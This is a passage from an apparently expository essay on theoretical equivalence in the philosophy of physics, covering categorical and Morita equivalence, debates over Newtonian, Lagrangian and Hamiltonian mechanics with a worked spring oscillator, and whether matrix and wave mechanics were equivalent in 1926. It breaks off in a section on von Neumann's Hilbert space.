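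- It is full: every arrow from F(A) to F(B) comes from at least one arrow from A to B.
- It is faithful: every arrow from F(A) to F(B) comes from at most one arrow from A to B.
- It is essentially surjective: every object of the second category is isomorphic to F(A) for some A.

Two theories are categorically equivalent if their categories of models are equivalent.

If a functor fails one of these conditions, the failure shows what the functor forgets. Weatherall and Meskhidze (2024), in *Are General Relativity and Teleparallel Gravity Theoretically Equivalent?*, use a classification that goes back to John Baez and colleagues. Small collections can illustrate it if the arrows are one-to-one maps that preserve whatever the collections have.

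| Condition that fails | What the functor forgets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Structure | Three objects in a fixed order have 1 map to themselves. Without the order they have 6, and 5 of these come from nothing in the first category. |
| Faithful | Stuff | Two cats and three dogs have 2 × 6 = 12 maps that send cats to cats and dogs to dogs. Without the dogs only 2 remain, so different maps have merged. |
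| Essentially surjective | Properties | Sets with an even number of members are also finite sets, but no set with three members comes from them. |

Philosophers mostly use this classification to compare amounts of structure. Removing absolute rest from Newton's space leaves Galilean spacetime. Adding 100 km/s to every velocity, as in van Fraassen's example, preserves all the structure of Galilean spacetime but not Newton's standard of rest. The functor that removes absolute rest is therefore not full, so Newton's theory has more structure.

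Weatherall and Meskhidze reach the same conclusion about teleparallel gravity. In that theory spacetime is always flat, and a kind of twisting called torsion produces the effects that general relativity attributes to curvature. Many non-isomorphic teleparallel models correspond to the same model of general relativity. That model has an identity arrow, but no arrow connects the different teleparallel models that map to it, so the functor from teleparallel gravity to general relativity is not full.

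The result depends on the choice of arrows. If a physicist also counts a uniform change of all velocities as an arrow between Newtonian models, the functor that drops absolute rest becomes full, and the two theories are categorically equivalent. The same choice arises for potentials in electromagnetism. Weatherall thinks this makes the test informative, because people have to declare which differences between models they take to be real when they choose the arrows. People who disagree about absolute rest will also disagree about the arrows, so they can't use the test to settle their dispute.

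### Where the tests disagree

Logical equivalence implies definitional equivalence, which implies Morita equivalence, which implies categorical equivalence. None of these implications holds in reverse. The order theories are definitionally but not logically equivalent, and the two geometries are Morita equivalent but not definitionally equivalent.

Barrett and Halvorson use two theories of a universe containing exactly one thing to distinguish Morita equivalence from categorical equivalence. The first theory has infinitely many predicates p₀, p₁, p₂, … and no axioms about which of them apply. The second has predicates q₀, q₁, q₂, … and infinitely many axioms: if the thing is q₀, it is also q₁; if it is q₀, it is also q₂; and so on. In *Theories Are Not Partially Ordered* (2020), they compare q₀ to a light switch that turns on all the other predicates.

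A model of either theory is in effect an infinite list of yeses and noes. The two theories have equally many possible lists, even though in the second theory a list that starts with yes must contain only yeses. Arrows exist only between models with the same list, and there is never more than one from one model to another. Any one-to-one matching of the lists therefore makes the two categories of models equivalent.

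The theories are nevertheless not Morita equivalent. If they were, some sentence φ of the first theory would translate "the thing is q₀". In the second theory, "the thing is q₀" implies every sentence or its negation, so anything consistent with it already follows from it. The same would have to hold of φ in the first theory. But φ is finite, so it leaves out some of the predicates p₀, p₁, p₂, …. Suppose it leaves out p₅₀. Then "the thing is p₅₀" is consistent with φ but doesn't follow from it, so φ can't be the translation. The categorical test doesn't detect this difference because the categories don't record which models a finite sentence can single out.

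Each theory in this pair contains a copy of the other, but the two are not equivalent. The predicates q₁, q₂, q₃, … behave exactly like p₀, p₁, p₂, …, and the formulas p₀, "p₀ or p₁", "p₀ or p₂", … behave exactly like q₀, q₁, q₂, …. So finding a copy of one theory inside another doesn't show that the second has more structure, because the first may also contain a copy of the second.

Laurenz Hudetz raised a more general worry about the categorical test, which Weatherall discusses. If we replace every model in a physical theory's category of models with a featureless point and keep the same pattern of arrows, the new category is equivalent to the old one but hardly amounts to a physical theory. Hudetz would also require that one can construct each model from its counterpart. Weatherall is not sure this is necessary, since a rich enough pattern of arrows may already determine what is inside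 the objects. In the category of sets, for example, the members of a set correspond to the arrows to it from a one-member set. The arrows in the light-switch pair are too sparse to do this. More modestly, Sarita Rosenstock would use the categorical test only to examine a proposed relation between theories that people already understand.

### Interpretation and the matching of predictions

Lawrence Sklar objected to Glymour in 1982 that a formal test ignores what theories are about. The mathematics that describes a pollen grain jittering in water also describes share prices. Replacing "position" with "price" turns every theorem about pollen into a theorem about shares. *Theoretical Equivalence and Duality* (De Haro 2019) gives a similar example from within physics, where one equation describes both the spread of heat and the diffusion of particles.

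The usual reply is to require that the formal map also match the predictions. Let E₁ send each model of the first theory to the observable state of affairs that it predicts, and let E₂ do the same for the second theory. If F₁ maps the first theory's models to the second's and F₂ maps them back, then

E₂(F₁(M)) = E₁(M) and E₁(F₂(N)) = E₂(N)

must hold for every model M of the first theory and every model N of the second. This excludes pollen and shares, because a grain's position is not a price. To apply the condition, one still needs a neutral description of the observations.

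Matching predictions fix the meaning of only a theory's observable terms. If the predicate in the example of p and "not p" stands for a property that nobody could detect, both theories make the same predictions, and the translation between them preserves those predictions. The theories still contradict each other if p means the same property in both, but they agree completely if the second uses p for the absence of what the first calls p.

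Kevin Coffey argued in 2014 that equivalence is a matter of interpretation. On his view, two theories are equivalent if we interpret them as representing the same objects with the same structure and laws. This would explain why philosophers who accept all the same theorems still disagree about electromagnetism and Newtonian gravitation, but it doesn't provide a procedure for settling their disagreements. Weatherall also points out that people can express an interpretation in several ways, so we would still have to establish when two interpretations are the same.

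Teitel (2021), in *What Theoretical Equivalence Could Not Be*, goes further and doubts that formal tests tell us much about anything except mathematics. People can use any sentence or mathematical object to represent almost anything. A community could use "all dogs have fleas" to mean that all philosophers have fleas, or deny a sentence by writing it in a certain font. So any two formalisms have the same content under some interpretations but not others. A proof of formal equivalence therefore supports a conclusion about the world only for a limited range of interpretations, and Teitel argues that defenders of these tests have not found a suitable range.

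Teitel's criticism covers attempts to dissolve philosophical debates by proving an equivalence. One such debate is whether spacetime exists in its own right or consists only of relations between things. General relativity normally describes spacetime as a set of points, but one can reformulate it with Einstein algebras, which have no points among their basic objects. Rosenstock, Weatherall and Barrett argue that the two formulations are equivalent in a sense that suggests they have the same amount of structure. They offer this as a way to make precise the claim that nothing in the physics depends on the debate. Teitel thinks the proof can't show that the two sides agree, because it concerns only the mathematics they use.

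Teitel is right that a formal proof can't by itself establish that two theories have the same content, but it does narrow the question. In the case of Newton's space, the proof shows that the map leaves out only absolute rest, and people can then argue about whether absolute rest is real. Someone who starts from interpretation alone may never notice that this is the only difference.

In the table below, a false positive is a pair of theories that passes the test although some people have good reason to count them as different, and a false negative is the reverse. The false positives are for the formal test alone, without the requirement that the two theories make the same predictions.

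| Test | What it preserves | When to use it | Typical false positive | Typical false negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical equivalence | Every theorem, word for word | Two lists of axioms in one vocabulary | One equation used for heat and for diffusing particles | Order with < and order with ≤ |
| Definitional equivalence | Every statement, once each theory has defined the other's terms | Different vocabularies for the same kinds of object | Pollen positions and share prices | Geometry of points and geometry of lines |
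| Morita equivalence | Every sentence, with new kinds of object allowed | First-order theories with different kinds of object | A theory with and without pairs, for someone who thinks pairs are further objects | Two formulations of topology, which the test can't compare because neither is first-order |
| Categorical equivalence | The pattern of maps between models | Physical theories specified by their models | The light-switch pair | Newton's theory with and without absolute rest, if the arrows omit changes of velocity and absolute rest is a fiction |

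## Newtonian, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics

William Rowan Hamilton developed a third formulation of classical mechanics in the 1830s, after Newton's and Lagrange's. The Lagrangian depends on positions and velocities, and the Hamiltonian on positions and momenta. Textbooks usually present the three as one theory, because each set of equations follows from the others. North (2019) objects in *Formulations of Classical Mechanics* that formulations can be equivalent in one respect and differ in another, so deriving the equations from each other doesn't settle whether the formulations describe the same world.

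### One oscillator in three formulations

A 2 kg weight slides without friction along a straight line. A spring pulls it towards x = 0 with a force of 8 N for each metre of displacement. Someone pulls the weight out to x = 1 m and lets go.

In Newton's formulation the force is −8x, so F = ma becomes

2ẍ = −8x, or ẍ = −4x.

The solution is x = cos 2t, with x in metres and t in seconds.

In Lagrange's formulation, the Lagrangian L is usually the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. The weight's kinetic energy is v² and the spring's potential energy is 4x², so

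L = v² − 4x².

The law of motion is the Euler–Lagrange equation,

d/dt (∂L/∂v) = ∂L/∂x,

where ∂L/∂v is the rate at which L changes with v while x stays fixed. For the oscillator this gives d/dt (2v) = −8x, which is Newton's equation again. The Euler–Lagrange equation comes from a condition on whole paths. The sum of L over time is the action, and small changes to the actual path between two fixed endpoints leave the action the same to first order.

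Hamilton's formulation replaces the velocity with the canonical momentum, p = ∂L/∂v, which here is 2v. The Hamiltonian H is usually the total energy:

H = p²/4 + 4x².

There are two laws of motion:

ẋ = ∂H/∂p = p/2, ṗ = −∂H/∂x = −8x.

Together they give ẍ = −4x again. Each pair (x, p) is a point in the system's phase space, where the weight's state moves along an ellipse.

On its way back out to the starting point, the weight passes x = 0.6 m at 1.6 m/s. The three formulations then give these values:

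| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Force | −8 × 0.6 | −4.8 N |
| Kinetic energy | 1.6² | 2.56 J |
| Potential energy | 4 × 0.6² | 1.44 J |
| Lagrangian L | 2.56 − 1.44 | 1.12 J |
| Canonical momentum p | 2 × 1.6 | 3.2 kg m/s |
| Hamiltonian H | 3.2²/4 + 1.44 | 4 J |

H is 4 J throughout the motion, while L swings between −4 J and 4 J.

North thinks Newtonian, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics suggest different pictures of the world. The Newtonian picture differs from the other two over whether forces are basic. In Lagrangian mechanics, velocity is by definition the rate of change of position, so position alone may be basic. But in Hamiltonian mechanics, momentum is an independent variable with its own law, which suggests that position and momentum are both basic.

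### The Legendre transform

The map from velocities to momenta is p = ∂L/∂v. The Legendre transform uses it to turn L into a function of position and momentum:

H = pv − L.

At x = 0.6, the Hamiltonian is H = pv − L = 3.2 × 1.6 − 1.12 = 4 J. Computing v = ∂H/∂p = 1.6 then gives back the Lagrangian, L = pv − H = 1.12 J.

Recovering velocities from momenta requires that, at each position, every momentum comes from exactly one velocity. The map from velocity to momentum and its inverse must also both be smooth. Lagrangians that meet these conditions are called hyperregular. The oscillator's Lagrangian is hyperregular because p = 2v has the inverse v = p/2. A first check is whether ∂²L/∂v² is ever zero. For an ordinary body, this derivative is the mass, which is never zero. L = v⁴ fails the check at v = 0. Its momentum is 4v³, and although each momentum comes from one velocity, the inverse v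 = (p/4)^(1/3) is infinitely steep at p = 0, so it is not smooth there. With several coordinates, the second derivatives form a matrix, which must have an inverse.

### Which quantity is "the" momentum?

One can change a Lagrangian without changing the motion. Take ½x², with a coefficient of 1 kg/s, and add its rate of change over time, xv, to the oscillator's Lagrangian:

L′ = v² − 4x² + xv.

The Euler–Lagrange equation is now d/dt (2v + x) = −8x + v. The left side equals 2ẍ + v, so v cancels, leaving 2ẍ = −8x. The new term changes the action only by the difference between the values of ½x² at the two endpoints, which is the same for every path between them. The actions of general relativity and teleparallel gravity also differ by a boundary term of this kind.

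The canonical momentum does change, to p′ = 2v + x, which is 3.8 kg m/s at x = 0.6. The weight is at rest at release, yet p′ is 1 kg m/s. The new Hamiltonian, (p′ − x)²/4 + 4x², still equals 4 J, and Hamilton's equations hold for p′ just as they did for p.

An experimenter who stops the weight and measures the impact will find 3.2, because the impact depends on mass times velocity, the kinetic momentum. But no measurement shows whether 3.2 or 3.8 is the right canonical momentum, the quantity paired with x in Hamilton's equations. Someone who takes canonical momentum to be a basic feature of the world therefore has to choose among infinitely many candidates without evidence. Choosing mass times velocity is natural, but it uses the velocity description to decide what the momentum description is about.

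### North's argument from structure

North argued in 2009 that Hamiltonian mechanics has less structure than Lagrangian mechanics and is therefore more fundamental. Barrett (2013), in *On the Structure of Classical Mechanics*, reconstructs the argument in three premises:

1. Lagrangian mechanics needs a metric, a measure of distance on the space of positions, because kinetic energy depends on the squared length of the velocity.
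2. Hamiltonian mechanics needs only a symplectic form, a rule that assigns areas to small patches of phase space. For the oscillator, the area of a patch is its width in x times its height in p.
3. A symplectic form is less structure than a metric, because areas and volumes follow from distances but not the reverse.

The oscillator shows that the symplectic form and the Hamiltonian together don't determine which variable is position and which is momentum. The change of variables X = p/4, P = −4x preserves areas and turns the Hamiltonian p²/4 + 4x² into P²/4 + 4X², which is the same function. Yet the new position X is proportional to the old momentum. Lagrangian mechanics doesn't allow this exchange, because however one relabels the positions, the velocities must be their rates of change.

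Barrett denies the first premise because a Lagrangian can be any smooth function of positions and velocities and need not contain a squared length. He wrongly takes his example, L = v⁴, to be hyperregular, but v² + v⁴ is hyperregular and makes the same point. If we restrict the theory to Lagrangians that do contain a squared length, the Hamiltonian contains a matching measure for momenta, just as the oscillator's mass appears in both v² and p²/4. The third premise is also doubtful, because in systems with more than one position coordinate a symplectic form contains more information than the volumes it determines.

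Swanson and Halvorson criticized a second version of the argument, on which fewer symmetries mean more structure. North took the symmetries of Lagrangian mechanics to be the relabellings of position, and those of Hamiltonian mechanics to be the canonical transformations, which can mix positions and momenta. Hunt, Carcassi and Aidala (2023) report two of the objections in *Hamiltonian Privilege*. Adding the same velocity to every body often preserves Lagrange's equations, but it doesn't relabel positions. For two bodies orbiting each other, some canonical transformations turn one orbit into another with the same energy but a different shape. These are different motions, so the transformations don't merely redescribe the same motion. Neither does exchanging x and p, which turns the oscillator's state into its state a quarter of a period later.

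North finds the mathematical structure that a formulation requires and attributes it to the world. Barrett, in *Equivalent and Inequivalent Formulations of Classical Mechanics*, thinks this method counts too many theories as inequivalent. Physicists can write general relativity with one plus sign and three minus signs in its metric, or with three plus signs and one minus sign. The models of the two versions aren't isomorphic, but hardly anyone thinks the world has one sign convention rather than the other.

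### Curiel's case for Lagrange

Curiel (2011), in *Classical Mechanics Is Lagrangian; It Is Not Hamiltonian*, agrees with North that the formulations are inequivalent but prefers Lagrange's. He starts with the quantities one can measure on a system and the ways it can evolve under every possible interaction with its surroundings, and tries to avoid appeals to simplicity or amounts of structure. He argues that the geometry of these possible evolutions is exactly that of the Euler–Lagrange equation and not that of Hamilton's equations.

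The main reason is that velocity is the rate of change of position whatever forces act. Lagrange's formulation builds this in, but Hamilton's doesn't, because there the relation between the momentum p and velocity depends on the Hamiltonian H. As Hunt and colleagues explain, Curiel would therefore admit only Hamiltonians consisting of a term quadratic in the momenta plus a function of position. So North and Curiel are reacting to much the same fact, that the symplectic form doesn't specify which variables are positions, which North counts as economy and Curiel as a loss.

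Curiel's restriction looks too strict. For a single coordinate, it excludes H = ½p² + p, which equals ½(p + 1)² − ½. Hamilton's equations then give ẋ = p + 1 and ṗ = 0, which describe an ordinary free body of mass 1 whose canonical momentum is v − 1 instead of v. This Hamiltonian differs from one he admits only by the kind of shift that turned 3.2 into 3.8.

### Hamiltonian privilege without metaphysics

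Hunt and colleagues also prefer Hamilton's formulation, but they take no position on the world's basic structure. They use "more fundamental" to mean more general, other things being equal. They derive the formulations from three physical conditions.

The first is that the state of a system amounts to the states of its smallest parts. We can then describe the system by the density of parts in each region of the space of states. This density shouldn't depend on units. But switching from metres to centimetres multiplies every position value by 100, so some other variable must shrink by the same factor. Each position therefore needs exactly one partner variable, and this pairing leads to a symplectic form.

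The second condition is that the present state determines all future and past states. Hunt and colleagues argue that evolution then preserves areas, which gives Hamilton's equations.

The third condition, motion equivalence, is that a system's path through ordinary space determines its path through phase space, and vice versa. Only Lagrangian mechanics needs this condition. A photon treated as a classical particle violates it, because photons of different momentum can travel along the same line at the same speed. The path determines the direction of the momentum but not its size. They conclude that Hamiltonian mechanics is more fundamental, because it covers the photon and, on their account, Lagrangian mechanics doesn't.

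This avoids North's difficulties, but the conclusion depends on which Lagrangian systems count. Hunt and colleagues set aside Lagrangians that aren't hyperregular because these don't determine a unique motion. If L is zero, for instance, every path is allowed, whereas a zero Hamiltonian describes a system in which nothing changes. But the Lagrangians of gauge theories such as electromagnetism aren't hyperregular either, and physicists use them constantly. Including them makes it harder to call Lagrangian mechanics a special case.

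Hunt and colleagues add that a Lagrangian depends on arbitrary choices, whereas the Hamiltonian is fixed up to a constant. But the Hamiltonian is fixed only after one has chosen the canonical momentum. For example, adding the time derivative of ½tx² (with coefficient 1 kg/s²) to the oscillator's Lagrangian leaves the motion unchanged but lowers the Hamiltonian's value at x = 0.6 m from 4 J to 3.82 J.

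### Barrett's three comparisons

Barrett finds that whether the theories are categorically equivalent depends on how one defines their models. The tangent bundle consists of every possible position together with all the velocities a system could have there, and L is a function on this space. The cotangent bundle has momenta in place of velocities, and H is a function on it. A symplectic manifold is a more general object, since it can be any smooth space with a symplectic form, whether or not its points consist of positions and momenta.

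Barrett compares hyperregular Lagrangian models with three versions of Hamiltonian mechanics.

| Models compared | What the arrows preserve | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Tangent bundle with L; cotangent bundle with H | The bundle and the values of L or H | Equivalent |
| Tangent bundle with L; any symplectic manifold with H | The bundle and L on one side, the symplectic form and H on the other | Inequivalent |
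| Tangent bundle with L; cotangent bundle with H | The bundle and the motion, but not the values of L or H | Inequivalent |

In the first comparison, H is hyperregular too. The Legendre transform turns each Lagrangian model into a Hamiltonian one with the same paths, and its inverse restores the original. This result makes the textbook view precise.

The second comparison fails for two reasons. First, some symplectic manifolds aren't cotangent bundles, so no Lagrangian model corresponds to them. An example is the surface of a sphere, which can represent the directions of a spin of fixed size. Second, the exchange of x and p is an arrow from the Hamiltonian oscillator to itself, but it doesn't come from any arrow on the Lagrangian side.

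For the third comparison, Barrett uses the Lagrangians L = v² and L = 2v². Both describe a body moving at constant velocity, so a map that preserves only the motion can connect them. Their Hamiltonians are p²/4 and p²/8. A momentum of 4 means a velocity of 2 in the first and 1 in the second, so the corresponding map between Hamiltonian models doesn't preserve the motion.

These results clarify the disagreement. North has the general symplectic version of Hamiltonian mechanics in mind, and Barrett's second comparison supports her claim that it differs from Lagrangian mechanics. But the comparison doesn't show that the world lacks a distinction between position and momentum. An observer can distinguish where the weight is from how fast it is moving, which is a good reason to keep the distinction when interpreting either theory.

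### Friction and constraints

A Lagrangian of the simple form can't always be derived from Newton's equations. Suppose oil on the surface under the oscillator adds a resisting force of −2v. Newton's equation becomes 2ẍ = −8x − 2v, and the original Lagrangian no longer gives the right motion. There are several remedies.

One is to add −2v to the Euler–Lagrange equation by hand, but this brings back a force that didn't come from L. Another is to use

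L = eᵗ(v² − 4x²),

with t in seconds. This gives the right motion, but the canonical momentum is now 2veᵗ and the Hamiltonian is eᵗ times the energy. The price of keeping the equations is that H no longer represents the energy of the weight.

A third remedy is to include the molecules of the oil, since physicists generally think that friction arises from more basic forces that conserve energy. North notes that Newton didn't require forces to conserve energy and that philosophers dispute whether this requirement is legitimate. If it is, friction is not a counterexample to equivalence at the basic level. But if a world could contain basic friction, Newton's formulation would describe it more directly than the others.

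The oiled oscillator has exactly one future and one past for each position and velocity. Its friction therefore doesn't break determinism or reversibility, although Hunt and colleagues exclude friction because they equate it with such a failure. Friction does shrink the area of a patch of states, measured in position and kinetic momentum, by a factor of e every second. To exclude friction, their second condition needs an assumption about how to count states as well as unique evolution.

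Constraints raise a different question about ontology. North's example is a pendulum with a bob of mass m on a rigid cord of length l. In Newton's formulation the cord exerts a tension of mg cos θ + mlθ̇², where θ is the angle from the vertical and g is the acceleration due to gravity. In Lagrange's, one can use θ as the only coordinate and write

L = ½ml²θ̇² + mgl cos θ.

This gives lθ̈ = −g sin θ, the same motion as Newton's method, without using the tension. One can calculate the tension afterwards from the motion. So although a realist about forces will say that L omits something that could snap a real cord, this omission doesn't show that the Lagrangian description is incomplete.

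Some constraints limit velocities and not just positions. Curiel describes two discs joined by an axle that roll without slipping on a curved surface, and he counts seven independent quantities in the system's state. Tangent bundles, cotangent bundles and symplectic manifolds all have an even number of dimensions, so none of them can be the system's space of states. Curiel sets the example aside as an anomaly.

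### When the Legendre transform has no inverse

In an irregular system, different velocities can give the same momentum. Take two bodies at positions x and y on a line, with the Lagrangian

L = (ẋ − ẏ)² − 4(x − y)².

Their canonical momenta are 2(ẋ − ẏ) and −2(ẋ − ẏ). Velocities of 1.6 and 0 m/s give the same momenta, 3.2 and −3.2, as velocities of 11.6 and 10 m/s. The momenta always add up to zero, so the Legendre transform reaches only part of the phase space.

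The Euler–Lagrange equations for x and y also reduce to a single equation, 2(ẍ − ÿ) = −8(x − y), which determines how the distance between the bodies changes but not how the pair moves as a whole. The common velocity can therefore vary in any way over time, whereas the undetectable velocity of van Fraassen's universe was constant.

Barrett conjectured that outside the hyperregular case the formulations are inequivalent by any reasonable standard. In *The Relationship Between Lagrangian and Hamiltonian Mechanics*, Bradley (2025) restores equivalence for many irregular systems by changing the models. Bradley keeps only the states that satisfy all the constraints, then treats states as identical if they differ only in what the laws leave undetermined. In the example, this leaves the distance u = x − y, with L = u̇² − 4u², which is the original oscillator and has an invertible Legendre transform.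 Bradley proves that the reduced theories are categorically equivalent if the original Lagrangian is "almost regular", which ensures that velocities with the same momentum also have the same energy.

The choice of Hamiltonian theory for the comparison is disputed. The Legendre transform produces some constraints directly, and others can follow from the requirement that these hold at all times. The "extended" Hamiltonian theory treats changes associated with both sorts of constraint as unphysical, whereas the "total" theory allows this freedom only for constraints that come directly from the transform. Pitts and others reject the extended theory because it breaks the equivalence with Lagrangian mechanics. Bradley replies that imposing matching constraints on the Lagrangian side makes the solutions of the two theories correspond again.

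Bradley's construction transfers the symplectic form from the Hamiltonian side to the Lagrangian side, so someone with Curiel's view could object that it makes Lagrangian mechanics Hamiltonian before comparing the two. General relativity presents a harder problem because its Hamiltonian is itself a constraint, and treating the changes it generates as unphysical leaves a theory with no meaningful evolution in time. Bradley accepts that the reduced theory may then lack some of the original's content. If it does, an equivalence between reduced theories wouldn't establish that the originals are equivalent.

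## Wave mechanics and matrix mechanics

Matrix mechanics and wave mechanics, the first two versions of quantum mechanics, were still unfinished when Erwin Schrödinger submitted a proof of their equivalence in March 1926. Matrix mechanics was less than a year old, and his own wave mechanics was about two months old. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, by contrast, were finished theories by the time philosophers compared them. Textbooks still present matrix and wave mechanics as the model case of one theory in two notations, but historians disagree about what the proof achieved.

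### Heisenberg's arrays

Atoms emit and absorb light only at certain frequencies. In Niels Bohr's 1913 model, an atom can have only certain energies E₀, E₁, E₂, …, and when it jumps between two of them it emits or absorbs light whose frequency is the energy difference divided by Planck's constant h. Bohr's electrons also moved in orbits, which nobody had observed. In 1925 Werner Heisenberg proposed dropping the orbits and calculating only with quantities that describe the jumps. Max Born, who worked with him and Pascual Jordan at Göttingen, recognized that Heisenberg's rule for multiplying these quantities was the rule for multiplying matrices, which are rectangular arrays of numbers.

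In matrix mechanics an electron's position is an infinite array X with one entry for each pair of levels:

Xⱼₖ(t) = Xⱼₖ e^(iωⱼₖt), where ωⱼₖ = (Eⱼ − Eₖ)/ħ and ħ = h/2π.

The brightness of the spectral line for a jump is proportional to |Xⱼₖ|². Momentum has a similar array P, and the two must satisfy

PX − XP = −iħ1,

where 1 is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. No finite matrices can do this. The diagonal entries of PX and XP have the same sum, so those of PX − XP add up to zero, but those of −iħ1 don't. To find an atom's energies, one looks for a P and an X that obey the rule and make the energy matrix H diagonal, with zeros everywhere off the diagonal. Its diagonal entries are then the energies.

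### Schrödinger's waves

Schrödinger described the electron by a wave function ψ(x). In one dimension, with mass m and potential energy V, his equation is

−(ħ²/2m)ψ″ + Vψ = Eψ.

For an electron bound in an atom, solutions that fade at large distances exist only for certain values of E, much as a string fixed at both ends vibrates only at certain frequencies. Those values are the energy levels, and the solutions are called eigenfunctions. Schrödinger took the wave literally and thought of the electron as a cloud of electric charge. By June 1926 he had settled on e|ψ|² for the cloud's charge density, where e is the electron's total charge. Physicists had used differential equations for centuries but had almost no experience with infinite matrices, so even the founders of matrix mechanics soon used his equation.

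### One number computed twice

An oscillator of mass m and angular frequency ω has energy p²/2m + ½mω²x². Wave mechanics and matrix mechanics give the same value for X₀₁, the matrix entry for the jump between the oscillator's two lowest levels.

In matrix mechanics the law of motion looks classical: Ẍ = −ω²X. Differentiating an entry twice multiplies it by −ωⱼₖ², so

(ω² − ωⱼₖ²)Xⱼₖ = 0,

and an entry can differ from zero only if the two energies differ by ħω. The lowest level therefore connects only to the next one up. Since P = mẊ, the entries of P are imωⱼₖXⱼₖ. The top left entry of the rule for PX − XP is then

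P₀₁X₁₀ − X₀₁P₁₀ = −2imω|X₀₁|² = −iħ,

so |X₀₁|² = ħ/(2mω). If we choose X₀₁ to be positive, it is √(ħ/(2mω)).

In wave mechanics the two lowest eigenfunctions are

ψ₀ = N e^(−mωx²/2ħ), ψ₁ = √(2mω/ħ) x ψ₀,

where N makes the integral of ψ₀² equal to 1. The same quantity is now an integral:

∫ψ₀ x ψ₁ dx = √(2mω/ħ) ∫x²ψ₀² dx.

The curve ψ₀² is a bell curve with variance ħ/(2mω), so the result is √(2mω/ħ) × ħ/(2mω) = √(ħ/(2mω)).

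For the 2 kg weight on its spring, with ω = 2 per second, this is about 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ m, hundreds of times smaller than a proton. For the two atoms of a carbon monoxide molecule vibrating against each other, it is about 3.4 × 10⁻¹² m, or 3% of the distance between them.

### The proofs of 1926

That integral connects the two theories. Muller (1997), in *The Equivalence Myth of Quantum Mechanics*, reconstructs Schrödinger's argument in four steps.

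1. Represent position by the operation "multiply by x" and momentum by −iħ d/dx. These operators obey the matrix rule, because −iħ(xψ)′ + iħxψ′ = −iħψ.
2. Choose a basis: functions φ₀, φ₁, φ₂, … from which one can build every wave function, each with total square 1 and each pair with a product that integrates to zero. Turn every operator A into the matrix with entries Aⱼₖ = ∫φⱼ(Aφₖ)dx. (If φⱼ is complex, use its conjugate.) Sums and products of operators become sums and products of matrices.
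3. Use the energy eigenfunctions as the basis. The energy matrix is then diagonal, and the matrices for position and momentum satisfy the laws of motion of matrix mechanics.
4. Go back the other way, and recover the eigenfunctions from the matrices.

Schrödinger was also adding to his theory as he went. The operators in the first step played no part in wave mechanics until he needed them for the proof. Wave mechanics also had no rule for the brightness of spectral lines, so he adapted the one from matrix mechanics.

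The American physicist Carl Eckart submitted a similar proof at the end of March, and Wolfgang Pauli outlined one in a letter to Jordan in April (Bolles 2004, *Einstein Defiant*). Like Schrödinger, both found the integral that turns operators into matrices.

The fourth step is the weak one. Schrödinger admitted in a footnote that he had not proved that every matrix has a corresponding operator. To recover the eigenfunctions, he noted that the matrices X, X², X³, … give the integrals ∫xⁿφⱼφₖ dx for every n, and he claimed that these integrals determine the functions under very general assumptions. The only theorem Muller could find to support this claim concerns functions that are never negative. But the oscillator's ψ₁ is negative for x < 0, and some of Schrödinger's other solutions are complex.

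Muller first thought a 1931 theorem could close this gap. Muller (1999) withdraws that claim in *The Equivalence Myth of Quantum Mechanics (Addendum)* and argues that the equivalence Schrödinger intended still fails today. For example, hydrogen's lowest eigenfunction comes to a sharp point at the nucleus, so the integrals for high powers of the momentum are undefined, and one can't use it to construct every matrix.

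### Was the equivalence of 1926 a myth?

Muller's larger claim is that, apart from the flaws in the equivalence proof, the two theories were not equivalent in March 1926, because each could express things the other could not. Wave mechanics contained wave functions and a cloud of charge spread through ordinary space. Matrix mechanics had no counterpart to either, and Heisenberg had deliberately left out both orbits and states of the atom. Matrix mechanics did have an equation for how quantities change over time, which wave mechanics lacked until June. Its founders had also begun to describe the electromagnetic field with matrices, whereas Schrödinger kept Maxwell's classical field.

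The theories also differed in their predictions. If an electron is in the oscillator's lowest state and a detector covers all the space to the right of the centre, half of the cloud is in that space, so according to wave mechanics the detector should register half an electron's charge. Matrix mechanics gave no reason to expect a fraction of e, and nobody had ever measured one. That summer Born used wave mechanics to treat collisions between particles, which matrix mechanics had no method for because it covered only periodic motions.

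The theories agreed only on four measured lines in the spectrum of hydrogen, the quantization of angular momentum, and the energies of a few simple systems such as the oscillator. In Worrall's terms, this is data equivalence. Schrödinger called the theories "completely equivalent from the mathematical point of view" but argued that his was the better physical theory because it gave a picture of what happens inside atoms.

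Hanson (1961), in *Are wave mechanics and matrix mechanics equivalent theories?*, had already denied that the 1926 proofs made wave mechanics and matrix mechanics equivalent as physical theories, though Muller rejects his reasons. Some writing for the centenary still repeats the older account. *From Heisenberg and Schrödinger to the P vs. NP Problem* (2025) describes the two as empirically equivalent, and Schleich, in *The Birth of Modern Quantum Mechanics*, says the approaches were rivals until physicists discovered that they were identical.

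Perovic (2007), in *Why were two theories (Matrix Mechanics and Wave Mechanics) deemed logically distinct*, replies that Muller holds Schrödinger to a goal he didn't have. On this account, Schrödinger wanted to show that the theories agree about one domain, the stationary states of Bohr's atom. He had already found that his equation gives Bohr's energy levels for hydrogen. He connected matrix mechanics to the same levels by building the matrices from the eigenfunctions, which required only the first three steps. Schrödinger called the fourth a "supplement". Physicists also didn't believe in full empirical equivalence at the time, since they were still using scattering experiments to test whether radiation and matter interact continuously or in discrete events.

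This is a good defence of the physicists' rationality, and it explains the layout of the paper better than Muller does. But if Perovic is right, nobody in 1926 had shown that the theories agree on everything observable, which is Muller's point too. Perovic also has to treat "completely equivalent" as an overstatement. His name for what Schrödinger proved, "ontological equivalence", is generous, since the theories agreed on a list of energies but not on what an electron is.

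### Von Neumann's Hilbert space

Between 1927 and 1932, the mathematician John von Neumann supplied the missing framework, which represents quantum states as vectors in a Hilbert space. A Hilbert space is a set of vectors that can be added together and multiplied by complex numbers. It has an inner product, which defines lengths and angles, and it contains a limit for every sequence whose vectors get arbitrarily close to one another. A quantum state is a vector of length 1 that determines the probability of every result of every measurement, though what the state itself represents is a separate dispute. Vectors that differ only by an overall complex factor of size 1 count as the same state. A self-adjoint operator represents each observable, or measurable quantity, which guarantees that the observable's possible values are real numbers. The average result of measuring A in the state ψ is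 the inner product ⟨ψ, Aψ⟩.

Wave functions form one Hilbert space. Infinite lists (c₀, c₁, c₂, …) whose squared sizes have a finite sum form another. The map between them takes ψ to the list of numbers

cₙ = ∫φₙψ dx,

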